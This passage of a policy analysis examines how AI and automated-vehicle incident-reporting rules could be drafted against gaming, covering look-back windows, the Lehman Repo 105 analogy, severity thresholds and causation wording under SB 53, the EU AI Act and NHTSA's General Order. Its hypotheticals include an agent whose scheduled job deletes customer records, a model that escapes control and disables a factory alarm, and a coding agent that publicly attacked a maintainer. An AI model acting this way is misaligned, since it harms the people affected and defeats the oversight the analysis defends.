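The wording of the window matters as much as its length. The UN regulation applies where the system was on, or "had been switched to 'on' mode within the last 5 seconds". A carmaker could argue that the second part covers only a system that was turned on during those five seconds, not one that had been driving for an hour and switched off three seconds before the crash. That reading would be strange given the rule's purpose, but McBarnet's advisers looked for such readings. The General Order's phrase, "engaged at any time during the period", does not allow it.

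A look-back window only applies once a reportable event has occurred. If a driver takes over from failing software and avoids a crash, the company has nothing to report. Some commenters in 2026 wanted the order to include near misses, but NHTSA declined because of the extra burden.

### Lehman Brothers at the end of the quarter

There is no proof that anyone has timed a disengagement to escape a report, but there is detailed proof of the same tactic in accounting. Lehman Brothers used a device called Repo 105 to record short-term borrowing as sales, most heavily just before the dates on which it had to report its finances.

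In a repo, short for repurchase agreement, a bank sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later at a slightly higher price. In substance, this is a short loan with the securities as collateral. Bushee, an accounting professor, explained to Knowledge at Wharton that standard accounting rules treat an ordinary repo as a loan, so the securities stay on the bank's books.

Lehman found that the accounting treatment changed if it handed over more collateral. In a Repo 105, it gave at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash (a version for shares used $108). Institutional Investor quotes Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, as explaining that accounting rules permitted Lehman to record a sale because the assets were worth at least 105% of the cash. The securities then left Lehman's balance sheet, even though it had promised to buy them back, usually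 within seven to ten days.

Lehman benefited by using the cash to repay other debts. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and $4 billion of its own capital, so its assets are 25 times its capital. It raises $10 billion through Repo 105 and repays other debts with the money. Its reported assets fall to about $90 billion, or 22.5 times its capital, and the bank looks safer. A few days into the new quarter, it borrows again and buys the securities back, and the ratio returns to 25.

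In 2007 and 2008, investors and rating agencies were pressing investment banks to reduce this ratio, known as leverage. Lehman held property and loans that it could not sell without large losses, so it relied more and more on Repo 105. Lehman used it to remove about $38.6 billion from its balance sheet at the end of the last quarter of 2007, $49.1 billion at the end of the first quarter of 2008 and $50.4 billion at the end of the second. The last two amounts were roughly double the bank's internal limit of $25 billion.

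Several kinds of evidence show that Lehman used Repo 105 to make its balance sheet look smaller in its quarterly reports. Its use of the deals rose sharply at the end of each quarter. Ten days before one quarter ended, an employee whose division was close to its target wrote that "anything that moves is getting 105'd". The deals also cost more than ordinary repos that would have raised the same cash, and all Lehman got for the extra money was the accounting treatment. The bank's former financial controller said that the deals' only purpose was to shrink the balance sheet.

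Managers also thought about how the pattern would look. One internal rule required staff to keep Repo 105 borrowing throughout the month at about 80% of its month-end level, and another capped the month-end amount at 120% of the daily average. A former controller said the rules were meant to ensure a legitimate business purpose. If Lehman had followed them, they would also have made the spike at the end of each quarter less conspicuous.

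It is less clear whether Repo 105 itself broke a rule. No American law firm would give Lehman the opinion it needed, so it got one in London and moved securities from its American companies to its London broker to do the deals there. Valukas left open whether the transactions technically met the accounting standard, but he found enough evidence to support legal claims over Lehman's failure to disclose them, because its published accounts described its repos as borrowing. Repo 105 may therefore have begun as creative compliance, but Lehman went further when it told investors the opposite of what it was doing.

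The Lehman and Tesla cases both involve a change shortly before a key moment, the reporting date for Lehman and the crash for Tesla. Lehman also left internal messages about the purpose, an unexplained extra cost, and a pattern that followed the reporting calendar. The only evidence about Autopilot is the timing, which has several other explanations. An authority that suspects gaming of a time window should therefore ask for design documents and the dates of software changes. If a carmaker's system began disengaging six seconds before crashes, a month after a five-second rule took effect, that would be much closer to the Lehman evidence than an average of under one second is.

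Lehman also shows that a longer look-back window deals with a change of timing but not with a wrong label. If the bank had reported its average daily balance sheet for the quarter, a device that it used mainly in the last few days would have achieved much less. But if it had followed its own 80% rule, the average would have looked nearly as good as the quarter-end figure, because the accounts would still have recorded loans as sales all quarter. Similarly, the number of seconds in the window doesn't matter to a developer that can call its system "inactive" while the system is still having effects.

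### Choosing the length

A longer window includes more of the events that a rule is for, but also more events unrelated to the system. If software contributed to a crash, the crash usually follows soon after the software stops, so each added second includes fewer of these cases than the one before, while unrelated crashes accumulate at a steady rate for as long as the driver is on the road.

The numbers below are invented. Suppose that in one year a carmaker's system contributes to 200 serious crashes. In 60 of them the system is still on at impact, and in another 90 it stopped within the previous five seconds. Suppose also that 100 unrelated crashes happen while the system is on, for instance when another car hits it from behind, and that each second of look-back adds four more. Let a missed relevant crash cost the public $10,000 in delayed repairs to the software, and let an irrelevant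 report cost $1,000 to write and read. Then

total cost = $10,000 × relevant crashes missed + $1,000 × irrelevant reports

| Window | Relevant crashes reported | Relevant crashes missed | Irrelevant reports | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At impact only | 60 | 140 | 100 | $1,500,000 |
| 5 seconds | 150 | 50 | 120 | $620,000 |
| 15 seconds | 180 | 20 | 160 | $360,000 |
| 30 seconds | 194 | 6 | 220 | $280,000 |
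| 60 seconds | 198 | 2 | 340 | $360,000 |

The first five seconds add 90 relevant crashes and 20 irrelevant reports. Extending the window from 30 seconds to 60 adds only four relevant crashes and 120 irrelevant reports. With these costs, 30 seconds is the best of the five windows, but the choice depends on the cost of missing a crash. If a miss costs only $3,000, the 15-second window is cheapest, and if it costs $50,000, the authority should choose 60 seconds.

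The calculation so far assumes that the carmaker does not react. Suppose the authority chooses five seconds, and the carmaker then redesigns its software to hand back control seven seconds before a foreseeable collision. If this moves 80 of the 150 reported crashes outside the window, the authority misses 130 relevant crashes instead of 50, and the total cost rises from $620,000 to $1.42 million, almost as much as with no look-back. The same redesign would change nothing under a 30-second window. A drafter who expects gaming should therefore choose a longer window than the table alone suggests.

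Two reviews of crash reports give an idea of how many irrelevant reports a wide window lets in. NHTSA's investigators took 510 Tesla crashes from about a year of General Order reports and set aside 50, about a tenth, as unrelated to Autopilot or lacking full engagement. That was fewer than the 56 they classed as accidental overrides. The share was higher for more fully automated cars. In a comment to the agency, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) reported excluding 25% of the separate crash records it examined because a person was driving, the event was not on a public road, or there had been no crash. The institute did not say how much of the 25% came from manual driving, so the figure is only an upper limit on what the window contributed.

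NHTSA estimates that each report takes about two hours and expects about 3,700 reports a year on driver-assistance systems. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, replied that the burden is larger because companies have to review every crash they hear about to find out whether it is reportable. That criticism is fair, but it weakens the case for a shorter window. A company has to look up when the system last operated whether the limit is five seconds or 30, so a shorter window would only spare it from writing some of the reports.

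IIHS suggested a better way to reduce the noise: the agency could record which level of automation was in use immediately before impact, so that researchers could separate out the crashes in which a person was driving. A drafter could also require the exact number of seconds between the system's last activity and the event. Anyone could then apply a five-second filter to reports collected under a 30-second rule. NHTSA could recalculate future trends for any shorter window, which would largely resolve its worry about comparing old and new data. The dispute over the crashes between five and 30 seconds could be settled by counting them.

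### When is a software agent active?

Except for a brief moment of ambiguity, a car's software is either driving or not, but it is harder to say when a software agent is active. An agent is an AI program that carries out tasks in several steps, such as editing files, sending messages or running other programs. SB 53 and the EU AI Act have no time window, so a long delay does not by itself exclude an event under those laws, though it does make the link between system and harm easier to dispute. A drafter who wants a more checkable test for agents cannot rely on a 30-second window.

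Suppose an agent that tidies a company's storage schedules a clean-up at 6 p.m. to run at midnight, and its session then ends. The clean-up deletes the customer records. The agent caused the deletion, even though it had stopped running six hours earlier. The General Order covers attempts as well as actual driving, and a rule for agents can also cover whatever an agent leaves behind, by counting the agent as active for as long as any program, scheduled task or permission it created could still take effect.

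A routine model update can let an incident go unreported, just as disengaging a system one second before impact can. Suppose one model prepares a batch of payments with the wrong account numbers, and overnight the developer replaces it with a newer model, which sends the payments as instructed. The developer could say that the old model was inactive at the time of the loss and that the new one did nothing wrong. The drafter can prevent this by applying the window to the whole service the customer uses, including every model that worked on the task. The attribution rule then determines which company must report.

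Harm may also appear long after the agent's work. An agent might write a flawed login page in March that an intruder exploits in May. A 90-day window would cover this, but if staff use the agent every day, it would also cover every other failure in the company. If the company has 400 outages a year, all 400 would fall within the window, including those unrelated to the agent. The definition therefore also has to require some connection between the agent and the thing that failed.

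| Drafting option | An event counts if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain look-back | The agent ran within a set period before the harm | A short period misses slow harm; a long one covers almost everything |
| Look-back with contact | The agent changed the affected file, account or machine within a set period | Misses harm from advice that a person followed |
| Continuing effects | Something the agent created was still able to act when the harm occurred | The company has to be able to trace what the agent created |
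| No window | The agent contributed to the harm at any time | Every late case becomes an argument about causes |

The second and third options work well together. A drafter might write that an agent was active if, at any time in the 12 months before the harm began, it changed the affected data, account or equipment, "directly or through another program", or if anything it had created or scheduled was still able to operate. This would cover the midnight deletion and the login page, and also the payments if the definition of the agent includes every model behind the service. The quoted phrase is included because agents often delegate work, and without it a developer could route each risky step through a separate tool.

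This wording still misses cases where an agent tells an engineer to use the wrong setting and the engineer types it in. To cover them, the drafter would have to add recommendations that a person followed. The wording also misses the software version of mode confusion. Suppose a technician asks an agent to watch a server overnight, and the session expires at two in the morning without a warning. The server fails at three, and nobody responds until eight. The rule wouldn't count this because the agent changed nothing and left nothing running. The drafter could borrow from the General Order and count any task that the agent refused, dropped or failed to start, if the user received no clear notice.

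The 12-month window is a judgement, and the calculation for cars applies here too. For agents, though, the practical limit is often how long the records last. If a developer deletes its logs after 30 days, nobody can show what the agent changed earlier than that, and the 12-month window is in effect a 30-day one. The developer could shorten it further by deleting logs sooner, and could cite privacy or storage costs. The rule should therefore require developers to keep a basic record of the agent's actions, without the content of conversations, for at least as long as the window. If a developer cannot produce that record, the rule should treat the agent as having been active.

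## Setting the severity threshold

A car's computer can record when its software disengaged, but a person has to assess how severe an incident was by counting the injured, estimating the cost of the damage or deciding whether a harm was "serious". The developer often makes this assessment. It has the facts first and would have to file the report. It can stay below a severity threshold by limiting the harm, which is desirable, or by lowering its estimate of the harm.

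### Why cases gather just below a cut-off

Tax records show how people respond to a cut-off. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied about a million Pakistani income tax returns a year from 2006 to 2008. Pakistan taxed a person's whole income at a single rate, which jumped at each of a series of income cut-offs. Economists call such a jump a notch. At 300,000 rupees the rate for self-employed people rose by 2.5 percentage points, so one more rupee of income cost about 7,500 rupees in tax. A trader who earned 305,000 rupees would have kept more money by earning 300,000.

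Self-employed people clustered just below the cut-offs, and unusually few reported incomes just above them. The clustering was stronger where the tax jump was larger. Wage earners clustered less, partly because their employers also reported their pay and partly because their tax jumps were smaller. About two-thirds of their clustering also appeared in the pay that employers reported, which is hard to falsify, so some had probably earned less, not just declared less. In 2008 Pakistan replaced the tax jumps for wage earners, and the clustering at the old cut-offs disappeared, which would not have happened if it had come from habit or a quirk in the records.

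Many people did not respond to the cut-offs, even when earning less would have left them better off. Among those with incomes just above a cut-off, between 50% and 80% of the self-employed and about 90% of wage earners stayed there. Kleven and Waseem attribute much of this to inattention and poor understanding of the tax. A large AI developer with a legal department is less likely to overlook a cut-off, so its response to a reporting threshold could be stronger.

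A duty to report is also a notch, because crossing the threshold takes the developer from no reporting work to all the work of a full report. Pakistan had a similar cut-off for income tax, where many wage earners making less than 500,000 rupees did not have to file a return. Wage earners clustered just below that cut-off too, but the tax rate rose at the same point, so the filing duty may explain only part of the clustering.

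The 2008 reform also suggests a remedy. It introduced points at which only the tax on additional income rose, and there was no statistically significant clustering at these points. A drafter can likewise make the cost of reporting rise gradually, by requiring a short notice for an incident near the threshold and a full investigation for a much worse one. Suppose a full report costs $2 million, and experts charge $200,000 for each 1% they can argue off a damage estimate. The developer would pay for a reduction of up to 10%, so with a $1 billion threshold it could avoid reporting incidents that actually cost up to about $1.11 billion. If the first notice cost only $200,000, the developer would pay for a reduction of at most 1%, and could avoid reporting only incidents that cost up to about $1.01 billion.

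Lease accounting used a cut-off of this kind for decades. Under the American standard that applied until 2019, a company had to show a lease as debt if the present value of its payments reached 90% of the equipment's value. Suppose a company leases a machine worth $1 million for five annual payments of $230,000. At a discount rate of 8%, the payments are worth about $918,000 today, so the company must show the lease as debt. At 9% they are worth about $895,000 and it doesn't have to, although it owes the same money for the same machine. Companies and their advisers designed leases to stay just under 90%. The standard had three other tests, including one for leases lasting at least 75% of the equipment's life, and meeting any of the four was enough. But advisers could design leases to stay under 75% just as easily. The replacement standard puts nearly all leases longer than a year on the balance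 sheet.

Reported figures can cluster on the better side of a cut-off even when it has no legal force. *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses* (Burgstahler and Dichev, 1997) found unusually few companies with small losses and unusually many with small profits. It also found unusually few small decreases from the previous year's earnings and unusually many small increases. No law penalises a company for losing a dollar instead of earning one, but investors, lenders and employees treat a loss differently from a profit.

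### Measuring the clustering, and its innocent causes

To measure clustering, a researcher has to estimate how many cases would have fallen near the cut-off without it. Kleven and Waseem sorted taxpayers into income bands 100 rupees wide, set aside the bands around each cut-off and fitted a smooth curve to the others. Extending the curve across the gap gave the expected number in each band. Then

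excess = observed cases just below the cut-off − expected cases there

If people have moved to the safe side, there should also be a shortage just above.

The same method would work for incidents. In this invented example, companies have to report crashes that cause more than $1,000 of damage.

| Estimated damage | Crashes expected | Crashes observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $701 to $800 | 130 | 130 | 0 |
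| $801 to $900 | 120 | 128 | +8 |
| $901 to $1,000 | 110 | 167 | +57 |
| $1,001 to $1,100 | 100 | 52 | −48 |
| $1,101 to $1,200 | 92 | 75 | −17 |
| $1,201 to $1,300 | 85 | 85 | 0 |

There are 65 more crashes than expected below the $1,000 line and 65 fewer above it. Companies appear to have lowered the estimates for about a third of the 192 crashes that should have been just above the line.

Some of the excess may come from rounding, though. Almost 60% of self-employed Pakistanis reported incomes in exact thousands, probably because they kept poor records. The tax cut-offs were also round numbers, so Kleven and Waseem corrected for rounding by measuring the clustering at similar round numbers where the tax did not change. Garages also like round numbers. If the band ending at $2,000, where no duty begins, holds 30% more crashes than expected, rounding could account for about 33 of the extra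 crashes at $1,000, leaving about 32 that need another explanation.

Researchers have argued for years about whether the jump in the number of companies reporting profits just above zero is real. Critics said it came from how earlier studies had selected companies and adjusted for their size. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that the critics had used profit bands of the same width for companies of very different sizes. With bands in proportion to size, the jump reappeared in the three largest of four size groups, though the evidence for the smallest companies was inconclusive. Burgstahler was defending his own earlier finding, but the paper also cites research by others showing that the jump disappeared after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American rules on company accounts, which a statistical artefact would not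 explain.

How companies avoided the losses is less clear. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, examined discretionary accruals, the part of a company's profit that depends on managers' estimates rather than cash received. If managers were inflating these to turn small losses into small profits, companies with small profits should have had higher accruals than companies with small losses, but both groups had high accruals. The jump also remained among companies whose accruals had reduced their profits. Dechow and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may have been too weak to detect the manipulation, but they also suggest innocent causes. For example, staff may work harder when a profit is within reach, and stock exchanges prefer to list profitable companies.

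A developer's incidents could cluster below a threshold for a similarly good reason, if its emergency team works hardest when an incident is about to become reportable. In that case, the rule would be reducing harm. To distinguish this from manipulation, an authority can look for a second measure that the developer does not control, as Kleven and Waseem did with employers' reports. If damage estimates stop just below the threshold but the number of customers complaining keeps rising, the developer has probably understated the damage. Even then, as Burgstahler and Chuk say of the profit figures, clustering does not show which companies are responsible, so it gives an authority reason to audit cases near the threshold but not to penalise anyone.

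The tax authority had returns from people on both sides of each cut-off, but an incident authority receives no reports of incidents below its threshold. It would see only a shortage of reports above the threshold, which looks the same as an improvement in safety. To tell gaming from a real improvement, it needs records from insurers or repairers, or a rule requiring developers to log smaller incidents.

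### What a developer could do

The wording of current rules allows several of the following ways to keep an incident below a severity threshold, though no AI developer is known to have used any of them.

A developer could stay below a severity threshold by splitting one event into several. SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion of damage apply to harm "arising from a single incident", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025). Suppose a model acting without human oversight attacks the computers of 20 hospitals in a month, and delayed treatment seriously injures four patients at each. The developer could report this as 20 incidents with four injuries each instead of one with 80. Splitting would achieve less under the EU AI Act, where serious harm to one person's health is enough to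 meet the threshold.

The California threshold is also unclear about whether the potential or the actual toll has to exceed 50. The reportable event is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Suppose an attack on a power grid could have killed hundreds of people but killed ten, because most hospitals had generators. The law could be read to mean that the risk materialised and the ten deaths are reportable, or that nothing is reportable until the actual toll exceeds 50. A developer that wants to avoid a report will choose the second reading.

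Developers can most easily undervalue damage when a rule does not say which losses count. SB 53 counts "damage to, or loss of, property". Suppose an attack closes a port for two weeks, destroying $150 million of equipment and costing traders $900 million in lost business. The total is $1.05 billion, but a developer could argue that only the equipment counts as property. SB 53 also does not combine harm to people with damage to property, so an attack that seriously injures 45 people and destroys $950 million of property is below both thresholds.

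The General Order's $1,000 threshold for automated driving is much harder to exploit because of its exceptions. Even below $1,000, the company must report if its car was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or object. The damage estimate therefore matters mainly in minor crashes where another vehicle hit the automated car. Those crashes must be reported if the damage is "reasonably expected" to exceed $1,000. An operator with its own workshop might expect to spend $900 on a repair that would cost $1,500 at an outside garage, and so not report the crash. A drafter could prevent this by requiring that damage be estimated at the ordinary retail price of the repair.

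A developer could also choose a more favourable harm category. Pakistan's tax rules offered a similar choice, because people paid the lower rates for wage earners if less than half of their income came from self-employment. Kleven and Waseem found that people clustered just below half. Under SB 53, one bodily injury is enough to require a report if the developer lost control of its model, but catastrophic harm requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Suppose an agent that manages a building's heating overrides a safety limit and three people suffer burns. The developer has to report this if it calls it a loss of control, but not if it calls it a fault in a system that remained under control, because three injuries are too few to count as catastrophic harm.

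The EU AI Act gives providers less to gain from choosing a category, since an event counts if it leads to any of the listed harms. But one of them, disruption of critical infrastructure, has to be both "serious and irreversible". Suppose faulty software cuts off electricity to two million people for three days before engineers restore it. The disruption is plainly serious, but the provider can say it was reversible. If there was no serious harm to anyone's health or to property, the provider has a good argument for not reporting. The wording also fits poorly with the two-day reporting deadline, because providers can rarely know that soon whether a disruption will be permanent.

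Finally, a developer could quickly settle with an injured customer, in return for confidentiality, before a doctor has assessed the injury. Under SB 53 and the AI Act, it could then say that nobody had established that there was an injury or how serious it was. Any existing duty to report would remain, but the settlement could remove the evidence for it. This would not work under the General Order, because an allegation of a hospital-treated injury is enough to require a report. A drafter can copy that rule by presuming that the harm alleged in a compensation claim occurred, unless the developer has evidence that it didn't.

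### A test on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked for coverage gaps instead of gaming. They built a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then applied it to ten real or alleged cases. Starting from 27 possible factors in AI rules and in fields such as public health and finance, they arrived at eight criteria:

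1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. The incident is not in an excluded field, such as military use.
3. It belongs to a short list that needs immediate escalation: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or loss of the developer's control.
4. It shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case assessors judge them together.
5. Harm has occurred in a recognised category and is at least "severe", the fourth of five levels.
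6. Containing it requires international coordination.
7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries.

The assessors work through these in order and reach one of three results. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means countries should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

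| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers' use of Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Met the conditions for immediate escalation |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss with little actual harm |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
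| Coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Warning of a wider problem, below the severity level |
| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Reported use of AI for military targeting | Discard | Excluded field |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |
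| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Linked incidents, cross-border spread and lasting damage |
| Russian-linked websites that planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Linked incidents, cross-border spread and lasting damage |

The procedure worked best for incidents with a clear beginning, severe harm and an identifiable role for AI. It worked less well for harm that builds up from many small events. For example, Grok users produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. Gomez and colleagues rated a single image two or three on their severity scale, so the case could meet the threshold only if they assessed the images together.

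Even then, the two cases of accumulated harm did not clearly meet the written severity test, which requires level four. Both scored only level three in each category of harm, because the scale did not describe distress, emotional dependence or lost dignity well, and the procedure had no way to combine several level-three scores. Yet the paper says both passed. The assessors seem to have relied on their own judgement of the total harm. They may well be right, but a developer applying the same scale to its own product could have left the score at level three.

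Ten incidents are also too few to measure how often a definition fails, and Gomez and colleagues chose them to cover particular kinds of risk, not at random. The last two cases overlap, since both include the same entry in the AI Incident Database. The same researchers designed the criteria, applied them and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They also did not check each incident against SB 53 and the AI Act. The exercise can show that a type of incident is hard to classify, but not what share of incidents existing laws miss.

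From the exercise and their reading of the two laws, Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that lead to missed incidents:

- The rule requires confirmed harm even when the danger is clear earlier and the harm would occur where the developer cannot see it.
- The rule assesses each incident alone, so many small harms never reach the threshold.
- The threshold is a legal phrase that nobody can measure in a developer's data, such as an infringement of fundamental rights, or a number so high that it excludes moderately serious incidents.
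- The rule looks for separate events, although some harms continue at a low level without a beginning or an end.

The paper rates California slightly too favorably on the first pattern because it quotes SB 53's whistleblower definition instead of the narrower one that governs reporting.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found some of the same gaps outside the United States and China, including the lack of any duty to report near misses or to add up related incidents. The two papers share authors, so the second does not independently confirm the first, but its findings suggest that a drafter who copies another country's wording will probably copy these gaps too.

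### Using several measures

Instead of relying on one very high number or on the word "serious", a drafter can set moderate thresholds for several kinds of harm and join them with "or". The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, which covers computer failures at financial firms, offers a set of measures to borrow. As Gomez and colleagues summarise them, its thresholds include:

- more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected;
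- a duration of more than 24 hours;
- effects in at least two EU member states;
- a financial impact above €100,000.

If any one of these were enough, the three-day power cut would be reportable for its duration alone, whether or not it was reversible. Using both a percentage and a fixed number of clients also prevents a firm's size from distorting the result. For a firm with five million clients, 10% would be 500,000, so the limit of 100,000 applies first. A firm with 20,000 clients could never reach 100,000, but it would have to report a failure that affected more than 2,000.

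The old lease standard also joined its tests with "or", and companies still evaded it. Alternative tests help most when a developer cannot evade them all by the same method. For example, the duration of a failure can come from server logs, the number of people affected from customer accounts, and the cost from an insurer. A developer that undervalued the damage would then still have to report the incident if it lasted longer than the duration threshold.

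### Adding up related incidents

DORA requires financial firms to combine related incidents that have the same root cause. A similar rule for AI would require the developer to count all 80 injuries at the 20 hospitals together. It would also apply when a developer split an incident on purpose.

The developer could respond by blaming each hospital's losses on a different root cause, such as an old password at the first, a missing software update at the second and slow staff at the third, although the same model attacked all three in the same way. Gomez and colleagues allow technical, capability-related and contextual root causes, each with its own time window, but someone still has to decide what caused each incident. A drafter can reduce disputes over causes by combining incidents that involve the same model and the same kind of harmful action within, say, 90 days, unless the developer shows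 that they are unrelated.

This works only if the developer keeps records of incidents that are too small to report. A hospital knows about its own four patients but not about those at the other 19. When several developers' models cause the same kind of harm, only an authority that collects data from all the developers can add it up.

### Reporting before harm is confirmed

Some events are dangerous enough to report before anyone knows whether harm has followed. The World Health Organization's rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would treat a few AI events the same way, including the theft of model weights and a model's help with a biological weapon. They argue that early reporting is justified when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the cause and the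 result. A developer may know that a thief has copied its model but not what the thief does with it.

In response to opponents' concerns, California's legislators limited some categories of critical safety incident to cases in which harm occurs. They also lowered the death threshold for catastrophic risk. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described catastrophic risks as those of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the final law lowered the first number to 50. For stolen model weights, the harm requirement matters far more than the lower number, because the developer may never learn about the harm.

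Early triggers will produce some reports about events that turn out to be harmless. Handling these reports will take little work if the list of triggers is short and the events are rare, as thefts of weights should be. It would take much more work for near misses on the road, which happen constantly. A developer could still argue about whether an answer amounted to "help" with a weapon, so the rule should describe the event by facts in the developer's records. For example, the trigger could be that the developer's safety staff classified the answer as useful to someone making a weapon. That could tempt staff to classify fewer answers as useful, so an authority should be able to check a sample of the answers they cleared.

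### Setting limits for continuing harm

Rules about incidents do not fit continuous harm. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If that counted as an incident, it would have no end, and daily reports would give an authority no new information. The figure also does not show how much harm the chatbot caused, since any group of several hundred million people will include many who are ill.

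Gomez and colleagues propose a tolerance limit instead. Banks already compare their fraud losses with a normal level and act when the losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, authorities would first agree on categories of harm, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure overlapping but different things. Developers would then monitor those categories continuously and report when the rate rose suddenly, kept rising over a set period or crossed a fixed limit. Suppose 70 of every 100,000 weekly users of a chatbot normally show signs of a serious crisis, and the tolerance is a 20% increase over four weeks. The developer would have to report if the rate reached 84 per 100,000 within that time.

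The fixed limit is necessary because a limit on increases alone would allow whatever level of harm existed at the start. A developer that began with 300 cases per 100,000 users could stay at 300 forever without having to report it. It could also change its detection software to flag fewer people. The rule should require a developer that changes its method to run the old and new methods side by side for a few months and disclose the difference. Reliable baselines will take time because they need far more data than developers now share.

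### Leaving out minor incidents

A threshold has to exclude some incidents, or the authority will spend its time on trivial reports. NHTSA added the $1,000 threshold when it revised the General Order in 2025, mainly to exclude crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car. After reviewing thousands of reports since 2021, the agency concluded that "fender bender" crashes were less likely to reveal anything it could act on, and that its staff should concentrate on more serious ones. It can still learn about minor crashes from consumer complaints and the news, and manufacturers must separately report safety defects.

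The agency still expects about 2,600 reports a year on less serious crashes of automated vehicles, which will take companies about 5,200 hours at two hours each. It estimates that complying with the whole order will take 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 before the revision. That reduction comes from several changes, including the end of monthly reports from companies with no crashes, so it does not show how much work the $1,000 threshold removed.

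NHTSA's argument is convincing for a single minor crash but weaker for a series of them. Suppose a software update makes automated cars brake sharply at shadows, and other drivers run into 200 of them, causing $700 of damage each time. Every crash is below the threshold, and the automated car is always the one that was hit. The company might have no crash to report under the General Order, even though its cars have a dangerous defect. NHTSA would have to learn of the defect from complaints, or from a separate defect report once the company had recognised the problem.

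A monthly count would close most of this gap with little extra work. The company would still not report the 200 crashes individually, but it would tell the agency how many times another vehicle had hit one of its cars from behind, and how many of those cars had been braking. The agency would easily notice a jump from ten to 200. The counts would also give it a record of crashes below the $1,000 threshold, which it needs to detect whether companies start lowering their estimates to stay under it.

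## Deciding which system and which company an incident belongs to

An incident can be serious enough to report and still go unreported because no company treats it as its own. Suppose a hospital buys scan-reading software from a small firm, which built it on a large developer's general-purpose model. The software misses a tumour, the doctor relies on it, and the patient dies. Someone has to decide whether the software caused the death. If it did, the rule must determine whether the hospital, the software firm or the model developer has to report it.

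A drafter should put cause and responsibility in separate clauses, because a company can exploit each in a different way. If the company can deny that the system caused an event, nobody has to report it. If it can deny only that it is responsible, the event may still go unreported, even when everyone agrees that it was an incident.

### Wording the causal link

SB 53 uses different words for the link between a model and a harm. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a public archive of AI laws, covers a theft of weights that "results in" death or injury and a loss of control "causing" death or injury. For catastrophic risk, the developer's activity only has to "materially contribute" to the harm. Lawyers often argue that different words in a law have different meanings. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and switches off a factory's alarm, and a badly maintained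 boiler then bursts and injures a worker. The loss of control contributed to the injury, but the developer could argue that the boiler caused it.

The EU's phrase, "directly or indirectly leads to", covers more. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* counts a malfunction as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. Lawyers call this a but-for test. The guidance's first example of an indirect cause resembles the hospital case. An AI system misreads a medical image, which leads a physician to make a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision that harms the patient. The malfunction still counts as a cause despite the physician's decision, because a correct analysis would probably have led to a different one. In another example, a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, so the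 employer never considers them.

The medical example helps explain causation, but it is less useful as an example of reporting under Article 73. Software that analyses scans is normally a medical device, so the provider would report the patient's injury under medical device law instead.

A but-for test also has to specify what to compare the event with. *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the test as whether the harm would have occurred without the AI system. In the Commission's draft, the test is whether the harm would have occurred without the *malfunction*, which can give a different answer.

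In this invented example, doctors working alone miss 50 of every 100 tumours of a certain kind. They miss 5 when the program correctly warns them and 90 when it wrongly gives the all-clear. The example assumes that a wrong all-clear never helps a doctor find a tumour they would otherwise have missed.

| Compared with | Tumours missed anyway | Extra tumours missed because of the error | Chance that the error caused a particular miss |
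|---|---|---|---|
| A correct warning | 5 | 85 | 85 / 90 = 94% |
| No program | 50 | 40 | 40 / 90 = 44% |

If the rule covers only causes that are more likely than not, the provider would have to report all 90 misses on the first comparison and none on the second, even though the error harmed 40 patients. The Commission's draft is less clear because it refers to both "reasonably likely" and "more probable", and a 44% likelihood might count as "reasonably likely". A drafter can avoid the problem by specifying a comparison with a system working as intended.

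Under the General Order, cause matters only when the automated car didn't touch anything in the crash. The company must then count the crash if its car "contributes or is alleged to contribute" to it, such as by braking. For example, an automated car might stop suddenly for no reason, and a lorry might swerve around it and hit a cyclist. If the lorry driver blames the car, the company must count the crash even if it disagrees.

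In 2026, NHTSA defended this definition as "both broad and objective", because it leaves companies few subjective judgements to make. The approach is harder to apply to a chatbot. Most road cases can be decided by whether there was physical contact, but a model can give bad advice without any, so a rule for models has to rely much more on the word "contributes".

### Blaming the doctor, the user or a criminal

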